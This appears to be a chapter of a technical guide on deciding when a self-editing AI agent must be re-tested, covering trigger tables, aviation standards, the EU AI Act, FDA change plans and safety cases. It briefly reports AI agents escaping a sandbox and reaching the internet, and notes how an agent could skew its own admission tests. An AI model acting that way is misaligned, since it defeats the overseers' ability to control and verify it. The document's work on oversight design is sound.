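For an agent that pays out money, the four-week release looks like the best option, since it gets most of the benefit of self-editing with a fortieth of the testing. It works only if the agent can't pick up new policies through its memory between releases. A few fixes can't wait two weeks. After the $48,213 refund, for example, the shop would want its cap in place the same day, either as an extra pinned release or as a limit in the payment service, which requires no change to the agent.

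## Deciding which changes require a new evaluation

Suppose the shop wants to show with 95% confidence that its support agent sends a refund to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, or less than once every ten days. It needs about 30,000 test runs with no wrong refunds, or about 47,000 if it allows one. Repeating the smaller test after each of ten edits a week would take 300,000 runs, 43 times the number of requests the agent handles in that week.

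The shop therefore has to decide which edits leave its earlier test results valid. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that invalidates earlier results and requires new tests. Stating it in advance matters because people have a reason to call an edit minor once it has proved useful.

Such conditions seem to be rare in practice. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) had five AI models score 34 files of instructions for AI systems. All five gave every file a zero for stating when it should expire, though the sample is small and the scoring method is Zietsman's own.

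### What each trigger catches and misses

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the configuration digest | Every edit to a covered part | A model that changes behind the same name; new kinds of request |
| A change to a named part (permissions, tools, oversight code, the admission gate) | Edits that let the agent do more or weaken the checks on it | Harm from any other part, such as a reworded instruction |
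| A changed use | New products, customers or countries | Gradual shifts that nobody announces |
| A measured change in behaviour | Harm from any cause, if the shop measures it | Rare failures, and anything the shop doesn't measure |
| An incident | Failures that no test anticipated | The first occurrence, and failures that nobody reports |
| Elapsed time | Slow changes that set off nothing else | Harm between the set dates |
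| A count of small edits | Small losses that add up | A single harmful edit |

The digest trigger would fire on every edit, 520 times a year, so it can't separate the edits that need a new evaluation from those that don't. It is still useful for making sure that every edit gets a decision.

A change to the admission gate should require a new evaluation because a fault in the gate affects every later edit. If a developer shortens the gate's time limit and some tests no longer finish, the gate will keep admitting edits, but on less evidence. The developer should run the changed gate on past edits known to be harmful and check that it still rejects them.

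Results can also become invalid when nobody has edited anything. Zietsman gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches an approved table of responses for every possible input, but the table assumes perfect sensors, so the assurance no longer holds if the sensors are faulty. The shop's tests may similarly assume that the delivery company's tracking data is correct. If the shop writes such assumptions down, it can check them from time to time.

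If the true rate of wrong refunds were 1 in 10,000, the agent would have about a 50% chance of sending at least one in a week of 7,000 requests, so one wrong refund doesn't contradict the test result. The shop should still find the cause. The chance of three or more in a week would be only about 3%, so after three the shop should stop relying on the result. The $48,213 refund would justify new tests on its own, because it came from a definite fault that other orders could trigger.

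Capping the number of edits between full tests limits the slow loss described earlier. If each edit may break up to 0.5% of working cases, ten edits could break 4.9% of them. At the cap, the shop should compare the current agent with the last fully tested version. The reviewer should also read all the differences together, since a harmful change spread over several edits may only be visible that way. Keeping a separate count for each part of the agent also helps. In the HarnessX run, a limit of five would have prompted a re-test before the sixth reminder, which cut compliance by 14 points.

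### Certificates that lapse when the agent changes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only switch the agent off. An outside body would test the agent before issuing the certificate, which would cover a particular model, prompts, tools and operating environment.

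A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent may need to ask for approval. To renew the certificate, the developer repeats the whole procedure, though Feng and colleagues allow a faster version for minor updates. They don't define "minor", so ten times a week someone would have to decide whether a change to the shop's agent qualifies.

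One proposed test of autonomy measures the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate. An edit that only makes the agent more competent could therefore raise its measured autonomy above the certified level.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, go further in sorting changes. Their working draft proposes a document called a Profile for each deployed agent, which claims that the agent works reliably within the scope

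$$S=(T,\,O,\,A^+,\,A^-,\,C).$$

Here $T$ is the agent's degree of autonomy, $O$ is its intended setting, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. The claim no longer holds if the agent operates outside any of these. Each Profile also has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it or require partial re-testing. In the draft's two worked examples, a Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

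The changes that ordinarily void a Profile include a new setting, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, and new ways for agents to delegate work to each other. These suit the shop because a program or a manager can usually recognise them. The list also includes any change to the model or scaffold "that can alter tested behavior". Nearly all the edits an agent makes to its own scaffold are meant to alter behaviour. Read literally, this item would therefore void the shop's Profile about every 17 hours. Hsu and colleagues do not specify which significant changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited re-testing.

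Their list doesn't include incidents or accumulated small edits, although they expect data from live operation to trigger some re-evaluations. I would add both for an agent that changes this often.

The Profile does cover one change that no digest would reveal, a decline in human review. At the second-highest level of supervision for agents that take actions, a person approves every material step. If the logs show that they approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Suppose a shop manager spent a minute reviewing each refund in January but only two seconds in June. The agent's files may be identical, but the January results included a working human check. The shop can test whether the manager still checks refunds by occasionally showing them an incorrect one, with the payment blocked, and recording whether they reject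 it.

### How aviation limits re-testing

Aircraft manufacturers have long had to decide how much to re-test after a change. The standard DO-330 covers software tools that help to produce or check aircraft software, such as a program that generates code. A developer "qualifies" a tool by showing that it does its stated job. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the standard, describes three situations in which someone wants to use a qualified tool again:

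- **Nothing relevant has changed.** The developer can reuse the tool if its version, data, requirements and operating environment are the same, and the new use demands no higher level of qualification.
- **Only the environment has changed,** for instance because of a new workstation. The tool's user can often handle this without the tool's developer, by showing that the earlier test environment still represents real use and by reviewing the checks made in operation.
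- **The tool itself has changed.** An impact analysis identifies which checks to repeat.

*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a similar process for aircraft software. A developer who modifies previously approved software first works out the extent of the change, its effects and the verification it requires, then carries out that verification and summarises the analysis for the regulator.

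In Zietsman's reading of DO-330, the test is whether a change affects the link between a tool's output and the safety objectives it supports, regardless of the change's apparent size. Changing one character in a refund rule might therefore require much more testing than rewriting the whole greeting module. This fits the earlier evidence that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Zietsman also says that under the standard a qualification is presumed invalid until the applicant shows otherwise, but AdaCore describes no such presumption.

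The aviation method requires an engineer to trace what a change can affect, which is much harder for a sentence in a prompt than for conventional code. The shop can use an impact analysis to choose tests, but it still needs to run a small general test after every edit.

### Limits that scaffold edits can't affect

Some claims about an agent don't depend on its scaffold. DO-330 allows a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, provided that its checks cover the relevant objectives and a single error can't make both tools fail. The shop could use its payment service this way. If the service itself blocks unapproved refunds above $100, that limit holds for every version of the agent, and the shop needs to retest it only when the service changes.

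The check has to be independent of the agent. If the payment service relied on the agent to identify an order's owner, an error by the agent could also make the check wrong. The service would need to look up the owner in the shop's own records.

Hsu and colleagues propose something similar for company platforms where staff continuously create and modify agents. The platform gets its own Profile, containing the claim that no agent on it can exceed stated limits on autonomy, actions and access to data. Software enforces the limits, and testers try to break them. A single successful attempt refutes the claim and voids the Profile of every agent that relies on it.

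Such a claim concerns only containment. An agent could stay within a $100 limit and still send $90 to the wrong person, so the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 refunds are wrong also needs evidence about the agent's behaviour.

### Triggers that follow the model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company reassesses catastrophic risks from its models. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It also commits to publishing an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than it has already analysed publicly.

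The policy doesn't list a scaffold change as grounds for reassessment. If a new scaffold improved an Anthropic model as much as one improved GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, that wouldn't clearly trigger an extra analysis, though the next regular report could take it into account. Anthropic could also judge that a scaffold had made an internal model significantly riskier. A policy of this kind offers the shop little guidance because it addresses catastrophic risks, while the shop's main concern is wrong refunds.

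### A trigger table for the support agent

The shop could combine these ideas in three levels of re-testing. The table assumes that it measures wrong refunds and wrong refusals separately.

| Re-test | When it is due | What the shop runs | Status of earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Any edit that sets off nothing below | 400 tasks, including 100 refund requests that the agent should refuse; the trusted reviewer reads the edit | They stand unless the new results differ |
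| Partial | New or changed tools or control code; a new product; ten light re-tests since the last wider comparison; a clear shift in a light re-test; one serious incident | 3,000 tasks chosen for the affected part, with simulated faults | Suspended for the affected tasks |
| Full | Wider permissions or spending limits; a change to the model, oversight code or gate; three serious incidents in a week; six months since the last full test | 30,000 tasks across all uses, plus tests aimed at the change | They no longer count |

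A program outside the agent's control should compare the old and new manifests and assign the highest level that applies. The agent's description of an edit shouldn't affect the level, and only a person should be able to lower it, with a written reason. The shop should also keep its rules on who may receive a refund in a separate file. If they are part of a general prompt, the program can't distinguish an edit to them from a change of tone.

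After the $48,213 refund, the shop can lower a spending limit at once and test for wrongly refused refunds afterwards. It must complete the full re-test before raising a limit. Whatever level the shop has assigned to a change, the law may impose further duties, for example if the change counts as a "substantial modification".

Suppose that in a year 416 of the 520 edits need a light re-test, 94 a partial one and 10 a full one. The count of small edits triggers about 42 more partial re-tests. All these re-tests take about 874,000 runs, compared with 15.6 million if every edit got the full test. That is still about 17,000 runs a week, more than twice the agent's traffic.

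Pinned releases reduce testing further. If the shop releases 40 edits every four weeks, it can test each release once, at the highest level any of its edits requires. If the ten edits that need a full test are spread randomly across the year, about seven of the 13 releases would need a full re-test. If the shop holds those ten edits for two releases a year, it needs two full re-tests and 11 partial ones, or 93,000 runs. Light tests of each edit would add 208,000 runs.

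### Three edits put to the test

The agent rewords its prompt from "Answer the customer fully" to "Answer briefly and settle requests quickly". The edit doesn't mention refunds, so the table assigns it a light re-test. Of the 100 refund requests that the agent should refuse, the old version wrongly granted two. The new version grants the same two and seven more, perhaps because it now skips a question about the order. If the edit had no effect, the chance that all seven changed decisions would be wrongly granted refunds is 1 in 128. The shop therefore gives the edit a partial re-test instead. With this threshold, at most about three harmless edits a year would be moved up by chance.

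A smaller effect could go undetected. If the new wording caused one wrong refund in 1,000 requests, a test of 400 tasks would have only a 33% chance of revealing even one. If the test missed them, the shop would depend on the wider comparison after ten light re-tests, or on noticing the wrong refunds in live use.

The payment service sometimes fails to reply, so the agent adds a retry loop that sends the request again, up to three times. This is control code, which requires a partial re-test according to the table. If the service paid the refund before its reply was lost, a retry could pay the customer twice.

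What the tests cover matters more here than how many are run. If the shop's dummy payment service always replies, the new code will never run, and even 30,000 tasks would not reveal the fault. A few runs will reveal it if the dummy service pays a refund but sends no reply. Hsu and colleagues include tool and network failures among the situations that a balanced test should cover. The shop can fix the code by giving each refund a unique number, so that the service recognises a repeated request and doesn't pay again.

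**A higher refund limit.** The agent proposes raising its limit from $100 to $1,000. This changes only one number in a settings file, but the table requires a full re-test. The old tests contain no unapproved refunds between $100 and $1,000, and a new sample of ordinary requests might contain very few. The shop would have to add expensive orders and attempts at fraud that were not worthwhile under the old limit. A manager also has to decide whether the shop wants the agent to handle such sums, since no test can settle that.

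Even a perfect result on 30,000 tasks would give less assurance once the refund limit rose from $100 to $1,000. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent would send about 36 wrong refunds a year, which could cost up to about $3,650 with the old limit and ten times as much with the new one. To keep the possible loss the same, the shop would have to show a rate below 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 runs without a wrong refund. It would be much cheaper to let the agent prepare refunds of up to $1,000 but have the payment service require a manager's approval for anything above $100.

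## Legal rules for products that change after approval

The shop chose the triggers for reassessment in its table and can change them, but for some products the law also determines when a change requires a new assessment. The EU's AI Act and the US rules on medical devices both let a company specify a range of changes in the initial assessment, so that making them later doesn't require a new one. This would suit a self-editing agent if someone can describe its edits before it makes them.

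The shop's support agent is mostly outside these rules. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that answers customers and pays refunds is subject only to the Act's transparency duties, such as telling customers they are dealing with a machine. It becomes high-risk if its output is also used in decisions on credit or insurance.

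Suppose the shop builds a second agent to rank applicants for sales jobs, and this agent also edits its own scaffold. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. The shop built the agent for its own use, so the shop is the "provider", the company that must show that the system complies.

### The test for a substantial modification

Before using the hiring agent, the shop must carry out a conformity assessment. This checks the agent against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

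1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The law then treats the agent as a new system, which needs a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this holds even if the same company keeps using the system. The shop therefore can't avoid a new assessment by arguing that it never sold the agent.

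Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen changes from its definition of substantial modification, so the exception mainly states what the provider of a learning system must do for a change to count as foreseen. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

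The Act takes its idea of substantial modification from EU product law. Under the official guide to that law, a manufacturer that needs a new assessment can reuse its old tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect. This resembles the partial re-test in the shop's table and is just as hard to apply to a reworded prompt.

The shop would do its own assessment of the hiring system, because biometric systems are currently the only ones on the high-risk list that involve outside assessors. It would also decide how wide a range of changes to document. It wouldn't need outside approval for that range first, though a national authority could later disagree with it.

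### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Omnibus rewrote Article 43(3) but left Article 43(4) and the definition in Article 3(23) unchanged.

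A high-risk system that was already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the shop starts using its hiring agent in autumn 2027, all the requirements would apply after the agent's first significant edit after 2 December, which could happen within days at ten edits a week.

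The Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an agent from before the deadline may never have had a conformity assessment, and without one it has no documented range of allowed changes to compare an edit against. An agent produced by an offline search and not changed afterwards could keep the exemption for years.

### Three edits to a hiring agent

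Suppose the shop did carry out an assessment. Its documentation lets the agent give retail experience a weight of 20% to 40% in an applicant's score, as long as the shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women stay within three percentage points of each other. The agent then proposes three edits.

| Edit | Foreseen? | Effect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the weight of retail experience from 30% to 35% | Yes | Shortlisting rates stay within the limit | No new assessment |
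| Add a tool that scores applicants' video recordings | No | New data and a new function, with possible effects on accuracy and bias | New assessment |
| Rank existing staff for promotion | No | A new intended purpose | New assessment |

The change of weight is easy to classify only because the shop documented it and can measure the result. If the agent shortlists about 30% of applicants, the shop needs about 4,000 test applications from each sex for an 80% chance of showing that the two sexes' shortlisting rates are within three percentage points of each other, even if the true rates are equal. It could use fewer by submitting each application twice, changing only the applicant's sex.

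Without the documented range, the same edit would be a borderline case. CERRE describes an HR department that adjusts scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may change, and CERRE considers it unclear whether the change is substantial.

The video tool adds a new function with new risks, which is one of CERRE's proposed criteria for a substantial change. A new assessment might not be enough to make it legal. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tool that scored applicants on how enthusiastic they looked would probably be illegal however well it performed.

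Ranking staff for promotion is a separate use on the high-risk list, and CERRE reads a move from one listed use to another as substantial. A tiny edit could cause such a move. For example, a manager might ask the agent to compare two employees, and the agent might save the procedure as a skill file. An expansion within one listed use is harder to classify, such as extending the agent from sales jobs to all the shop's vacancies.

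Not every unforeseen edit is substantial. If the agent adds a short pause before retrying a failed request to the interview calendar, the edit probably doesn't affect compliance. But someone has to decide that for each unforeseen edit, and according to CERRE, the changes that can alter a system's risks include new tools, agent scaffolding and prompts that unlock new capabilities.

Small edits can also add up to a substantial change. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically checking the combined effect of these edits, but warns that this would add work. It also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime, which would benefit companies that update their products constantly. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE states that its authors work independently.

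### Whether an agent's own edits can count as foreseen

The Act's definition of an AI system includes "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues take to cover accumulated memory and adjustment to feedback. But the definition only determines which systems the Act regulates. An edit counts as foreseen only if the conformity assessment covers it, and a general warning that the agent will adapt is not evidence that later versions will comply.

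Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The hiring agent might still comply if the shop logs and tests every edit. An agent that writes new policies into free-text memory would have a serious problem, because no version record shows when its behaviour changed.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether the learning exception covers code that an agent writes. Recital 128, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that rewrites its own ranking routine. When a conventional system learns from new data, its provider can't list every future weight in advance and can only document limits on how the system may change. If documenting limits is enough for weights, it could also be enough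 for code.

However, the same recital gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment, and an agent that edits its control code can change its architecture. The exception also requires the provider to determine the changes in advance, but if the shop's documentation lets the agent fix whatever goes wrong, the agent determines them instead.

New code can also add abilities that retraining can't. Retraining a program that scores job applications may make its scores worse, but a few lines of new code could let it search applicants' social media accounts. The case for the exception is therefore much stronger for edits that adjust a fixed function, such as changing the weight given to retail experience, than for edits that add tools or data sources.

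No official guidance resolves this yet. The European Commission confirms that its rules for AI systems cover agents, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". In June 2026 it was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) treats the legal test as a question of when a system stops being the same system. In his example, a hospital uses a program to sort emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the new explanations are useless in conversations with patients' families.

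Ferrario argues that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, and the degree to which it meets them. By this standard, the sorting program became a new system unless the provider had planned the changes. The example is a good reason for the hiring agent's documented limits to cover more than accuracy. But taken literally, the standard would also make an agent a new system whenever it improved, so a regulator would have to allow some tolerance.

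Even an edit clearly within the documented range can cause trouble for the agent's users. Suppose a recruiter has learned that the hiring agent underrates people with career breaks, and moves them up the list by hand. If an edit fixes the fault and nobody tells the recruiter, he or she will now rank those applicants too high. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that the Act doesn't settle how to inform users of such permitted changes. They propose thresholds above which the provider must tell users, since announcing every edit would make the important ones easy to miss.

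### Where the system ends

Judging how much a system has changed requires knowing what belongs to it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that links four programs from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses the first program's estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm.

The vendor of the risk program releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients, as its approved plan allows. The ward program now receives scores that are distributed differently from those it was tested on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither program, taken separately, has undergone a substantial modification, but the hospital's patients may be less safe.

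One answer is to assess linked programs together. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 take this approach to classifying systems as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and the same applies to agents that coordinate their actions. If regulators assessed modifications this way, they could see the hospital's problem, but many more changes would count as modifications. For example, if the hiring agent sent foreign CVs to another company's agent for translation, an update to the translation agent would change the shop's system. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of such changes.

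Responsibility is also unclear if the shop buys the hiring agent instead of building it. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. The Omnibus now requires the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where these are relevant to compliance. But if the agent edits itself in response to the shop's feedback, the vendor and the shop could each argue that the other made the change.

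Some agents have no assessed version to compare with. Suppose many customers ask the support agent whether they can pay in instalments, and it writes a tool that estimates whether each customer can afford to. That is a credit decision, so the agent is now operating in a high-risk area, though nobody at the shop chose this. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider. CERRE considers that rule poorly suited to cases where the new purpose results from the agent's own behaviour.

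The shop can reduce the uncertainty by setting the boundary itself. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An affordability tool would not be on the support agent's list, so the shop could block it automatically and leave the decision to a person.

### The FDA's plan for changes to medical devices

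The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Before selling many kinds of medical device, a manufacturer has to make a marketing submission with evidence that the device is safe and effective. It can include a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August 2025, recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device contain three parts. The examples here are for an imaginary program that flags possible strokes on brain scans:

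- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the program to read scans from two more brands of scanner.
- **A protocol for developing, validating and implementing them.** The new version must find at least 90% of the strokes in 500 fresh scans from each brand, and must do no worse than the old version on the original scanners.
- **An assessment of their impact.** Retraining could improve results on one brand at the expense of another, so the protocol measures each brand separately.

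The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each planned change without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. In the EU, by contrast, the shop would both write and assess the range for the hiring agent.

The plan covers only the changes it describes, and the ordinary rules apply to any others. The most common route to market is to show that a device resembles an existing one. A manufacturer that took this route needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. Using the stroke program to look for tumours would require a new submission, and changing the plan itself, for example by lowering the 90% pass mark, generally would too. A minor repair that has no significant effect on safety or effectiveness doesn't require a submission, with or without a plan.

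Open-ended code edits fit this format poorly. A description such as "The agent will correct the causes of its failures" doesn't identify a specific modification. The protocol is easier to write, because an admission gate can apply the same tests to every edit. The impact assessment is the hardest part, because a manufacturer can't analyse the risks of an edit that nobody has thought of yet. Even with advance notice, an assessor might well have approved the three-attempt workflow that eliminated most of the refusals by Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

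Even a list of specific edits can be hard to assess, because edits interact. If an agent may make or omit each of ten planned changes, it has 1,024 possible versions. The manufacturer could test each change separately before release but would have to test each combination when the agent proposed it.

### The gap in US bank guidance

Guidance for US banks from April 2026 doesn't cover agentic AI. A bank with a self-editing credit-screening agent like the one in Akhtyamov's simulation therefore can't use the guidance to decide which edits need fresh approval. The bank must still follow lending and consumer protection laws. It has to set its own threshold for reapproval, and may have to defend that threshold after something goes wrong.

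### What a designer has to settle in advance

To get a range of changes approved, a designer has to build an agent that can't make changes outside it. A written promise isn't enough if the agent can edit any file. For the hiring agent, the shop could store the scoring weights in a settings file that the agent may edit, and have a separate program reject any value outside the documented limits. The shop would keep the list of tools, data sources, permitted uses, human review rules and tests in files that the agent can read but not change.

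Each permitted kind of edit needs a limit the shop can measure. Because small losses add up, the limit should apply to the whole series of edits, like the three-point limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates.

The shop also needs evidence for the whole range before release. If it tests the agent only with retail experience counting for 30% of the score, it has little basis for permitting 20% or 40%, so it should also test both ends. The more settings the agent may change, the more combinations the shop has to test or leave to the admission gate. A wide range reduces the number of later assessments but requires much more evidence before release.

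Some useful edits will always fall outside the range. The agent can still write them, but they must remain proposals until the shop has checked whether they are substantial and completed any new assessment they require. Pinned releases make this practical because the shop can assess all the edits in a release together.

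## Safety cases for an agent that keeps changing

An assessor who approves a range of edits in advance needs reasons to believe that versions nobody has written yet will be safe. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument usually stays valid until the next design change, which could come after 17 hours for the shop's support agent.

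### A safety case for the frozen agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) describes safety cases in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test log, establishes a fact, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the shop freezes its agent and finds no wrong refunds in 3,000 fresh test tasks. This result covers only the test tasks. To claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 customer requests will lead to a wrong refund, the shop argues that a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would very probably have produced at least one in the test. This argument assumes that the tasks resemble real requests and that the tested version is the one running, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

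The shop's main claim is that the agent is acceptably safe to answer customers and pay refunds. Customers often mistype their order numbers, so the agent might edit its code to look up orders by email address. The table lists the claims that support the main claim and shows how this edit would affect each one.

| Claim | Evidence | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests lead to a refund to the wrong person | 3,000 fresh tasks with no wrong refunds | No longer supported |
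| The test tasks resemble real requests | Random sample of last month's requests | Stands |
| The tested version is the one running | Digest check at every start | False |
| No unapproved refund exceeds $100 | The payment service blocks larger ones; testers failed to get round it | Stands |
| Staff can switch the agent off within five minutes | Monthly drill, using a switch outside the agent | Stands |

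After the edit, couples who share an email address could receive refunds for each other's orders. The old tests ran on code that couldn't make this mistake, so they no longer support the claim about wrong refunds. The main claim depends on that one, so it loses its support too. The claim about wrong refunds could still be true, and the edit may even have reduced them.

### Arguing for each version or for the process

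The shop can repair the safety case by making the argument again for each version. Most of the structure carries over, and the shop only has to replace the evidence for the affected claims. This works well for a release every four weeks, but with continuous edits the shop would have to collect new evidence 520 times a year.

Alternatively, the shop can argue that its process for admitting edits keeps every version within stated limits. Suppose the limits are that the agent handles at least 90% of requests correctly and sends wrong refunds in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The argument would run as follows:

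1. The released version was within the limits.
2. The admission gate's tests are good enough to reject any edit that would take the agent outside them.
3. The agent can't alter the gate.
4. The small losses that the gate allows don't add up to a breach.
5. If a bad version takes effect anyway, monitoring leads to a rollback before it has done more than a stated amount of harm.
6. Therefore, at any time, either the running version is within the limits or the shop will replace it before the harm exceeds that amount.

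This resembles a proof by induction, in which the starting point is safe and every step preserves safety, except that here each step has some chance of error.

**Adequate tests.** The shop can get evidence for this premise by planting harmful edits and counting how many the gate rejects. If the gate rejects all 60 planted edits, its true miss rate for edits like these is probably below 5%. At a 5% miss rate, an agent that proposed five harmful edits a year would still have a 23% chance each year of getting at least one through.

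The planted edits also come from people who already know what to look for, so they leave out surprises like the disabled website check in Roesner and Kohno's experiment. A gate that runs 400 tasks per edit can easily miss even a known harm that is rare. So for rare harms, this premise is false for any gate small enough for the shop to run on every edit.

**A gate the agent can't alter.** This premise is easier to support because the gate can run under a separate account with its tests in read-only storage. The shop still has to check that the separation works in practice. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September 2026 incident in which a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. The agent may also influence the gate without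 touching its files. If the shop draws its protected cases from requests that the agent marked as resolved, an agent that wrongly marks refused refunds as resolved affects which cases it is tested on.

**No accumulation of losses.** Comparing every candidate with the originally released version, or sharing one error allowance over the whole series, gives this premise reasonable support. Either method requires the extra test data described earlier.

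**Rollback in time.** OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. The shop's agent receives a request about every 86 seconds, so a switch that fast would usually stop it before the next one. Noticing the fault can take much longer. OpenAI's monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, but a misdirected refund may go unnoticed until a customer complains two weeks later. By then the agent will have handled 14,000 requests and adopted 20 more edits on top of the faulty one.

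The premises also depend on each other. If the shop is 90% sure of each of the three premises about the gate and accumulated losses, the probability that all three are true could be as low as 70%. Monitoring that caught 90% of the remaining 30% of cases would raise this figure to 97%. But if the shop didn't think to test for a harm, it probably doesn't monitor for it either, so the real figure is likely to be much closer to 70%.

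### Limits that hold for any scaffold

The limits that the payment service enforces don't depend on the gate at all. Suppose the service applies these rules:

- It pays a refund only to the card that paid for the order, according to the shop's own records.
- Without a manager's approval, it refunds no more than $100 on any one order and no more than $3,000 a day in total.

If every payment goes through this service, no edit, even one influenced by an attacker, can send a refund to a stranger's card or lose more than $3,000 a day in unapproved refunds. The couple who share an email address would also be safe, since the money would go back to whichever of them paid.

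The $100 limit must apply to each order, because if it applied to each refund, the agent could pay $1,000 on one order in ten parts. The agent must also have no other way to give away money. If it can issue discount codes, an edit could make it compensate customers with $500 codes, which would not pass through the payment service. The evidence for the claim should therefore include a list of every account and key the agent holds, as well as attempts to break the limits.

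Hard limits also block some useful behaviour. For example, a customer whose card has expired would have to wait for a member of staff. The agent could still grant refunds that the shop's policy doesn't allow, costing up to $42,000 over two weeks, so the safety case still needs some evidence about the agent's behaviour.

The limits work only if the software that enforces them does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. The shop needs less than this, but it should try again to break the limits when the agent gets a more capable model, even if the payment service hasn't changed.

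### Updating the argument from live evidence

A dynamic safety case ties its claims to measurements from the running system, so the argument changes when the measurements do. Lee and colleagues describe a set of tools for this. A builder tool assembles the case and updates it with new test and monitoring results. A validator tool, intended for government bodies or accredited assessors, checks that the case is complete and the evidence is authentic. A registry stores approved versions so that overseers can trace changes.

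In the shop's case, the claim that the test tasks resemble real requests could depend on the condition that the tests include every type of request that makes up more than 1% of traffic. Suppose the shop starts selling subscriptions, which the tests don't cover, and within a month requests about them make up 2% of traffic. The software marks the claim as unsupported, then follows the links upwards and marks the claim about wrong refunds and the main claim. The shop needs to have decided beforehand what happens next. It might send subscription requests to staff until it has tested the agent on them. Sending them to staff restores the argument for all other requests.

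Without such links, someone has to notice that a change in sales has undermined a claim about refunds. But *A Structured Approach* also identifies features of AI systems that cause trouble for safety cases, and live updating doesn't remove them:

- **People discover some capabilities late.** Unexpected behaviour may appear only in use or in tests that closely resemble it. Software can update the claims in the safety case, but it can't flag a harm that no claim mentions.
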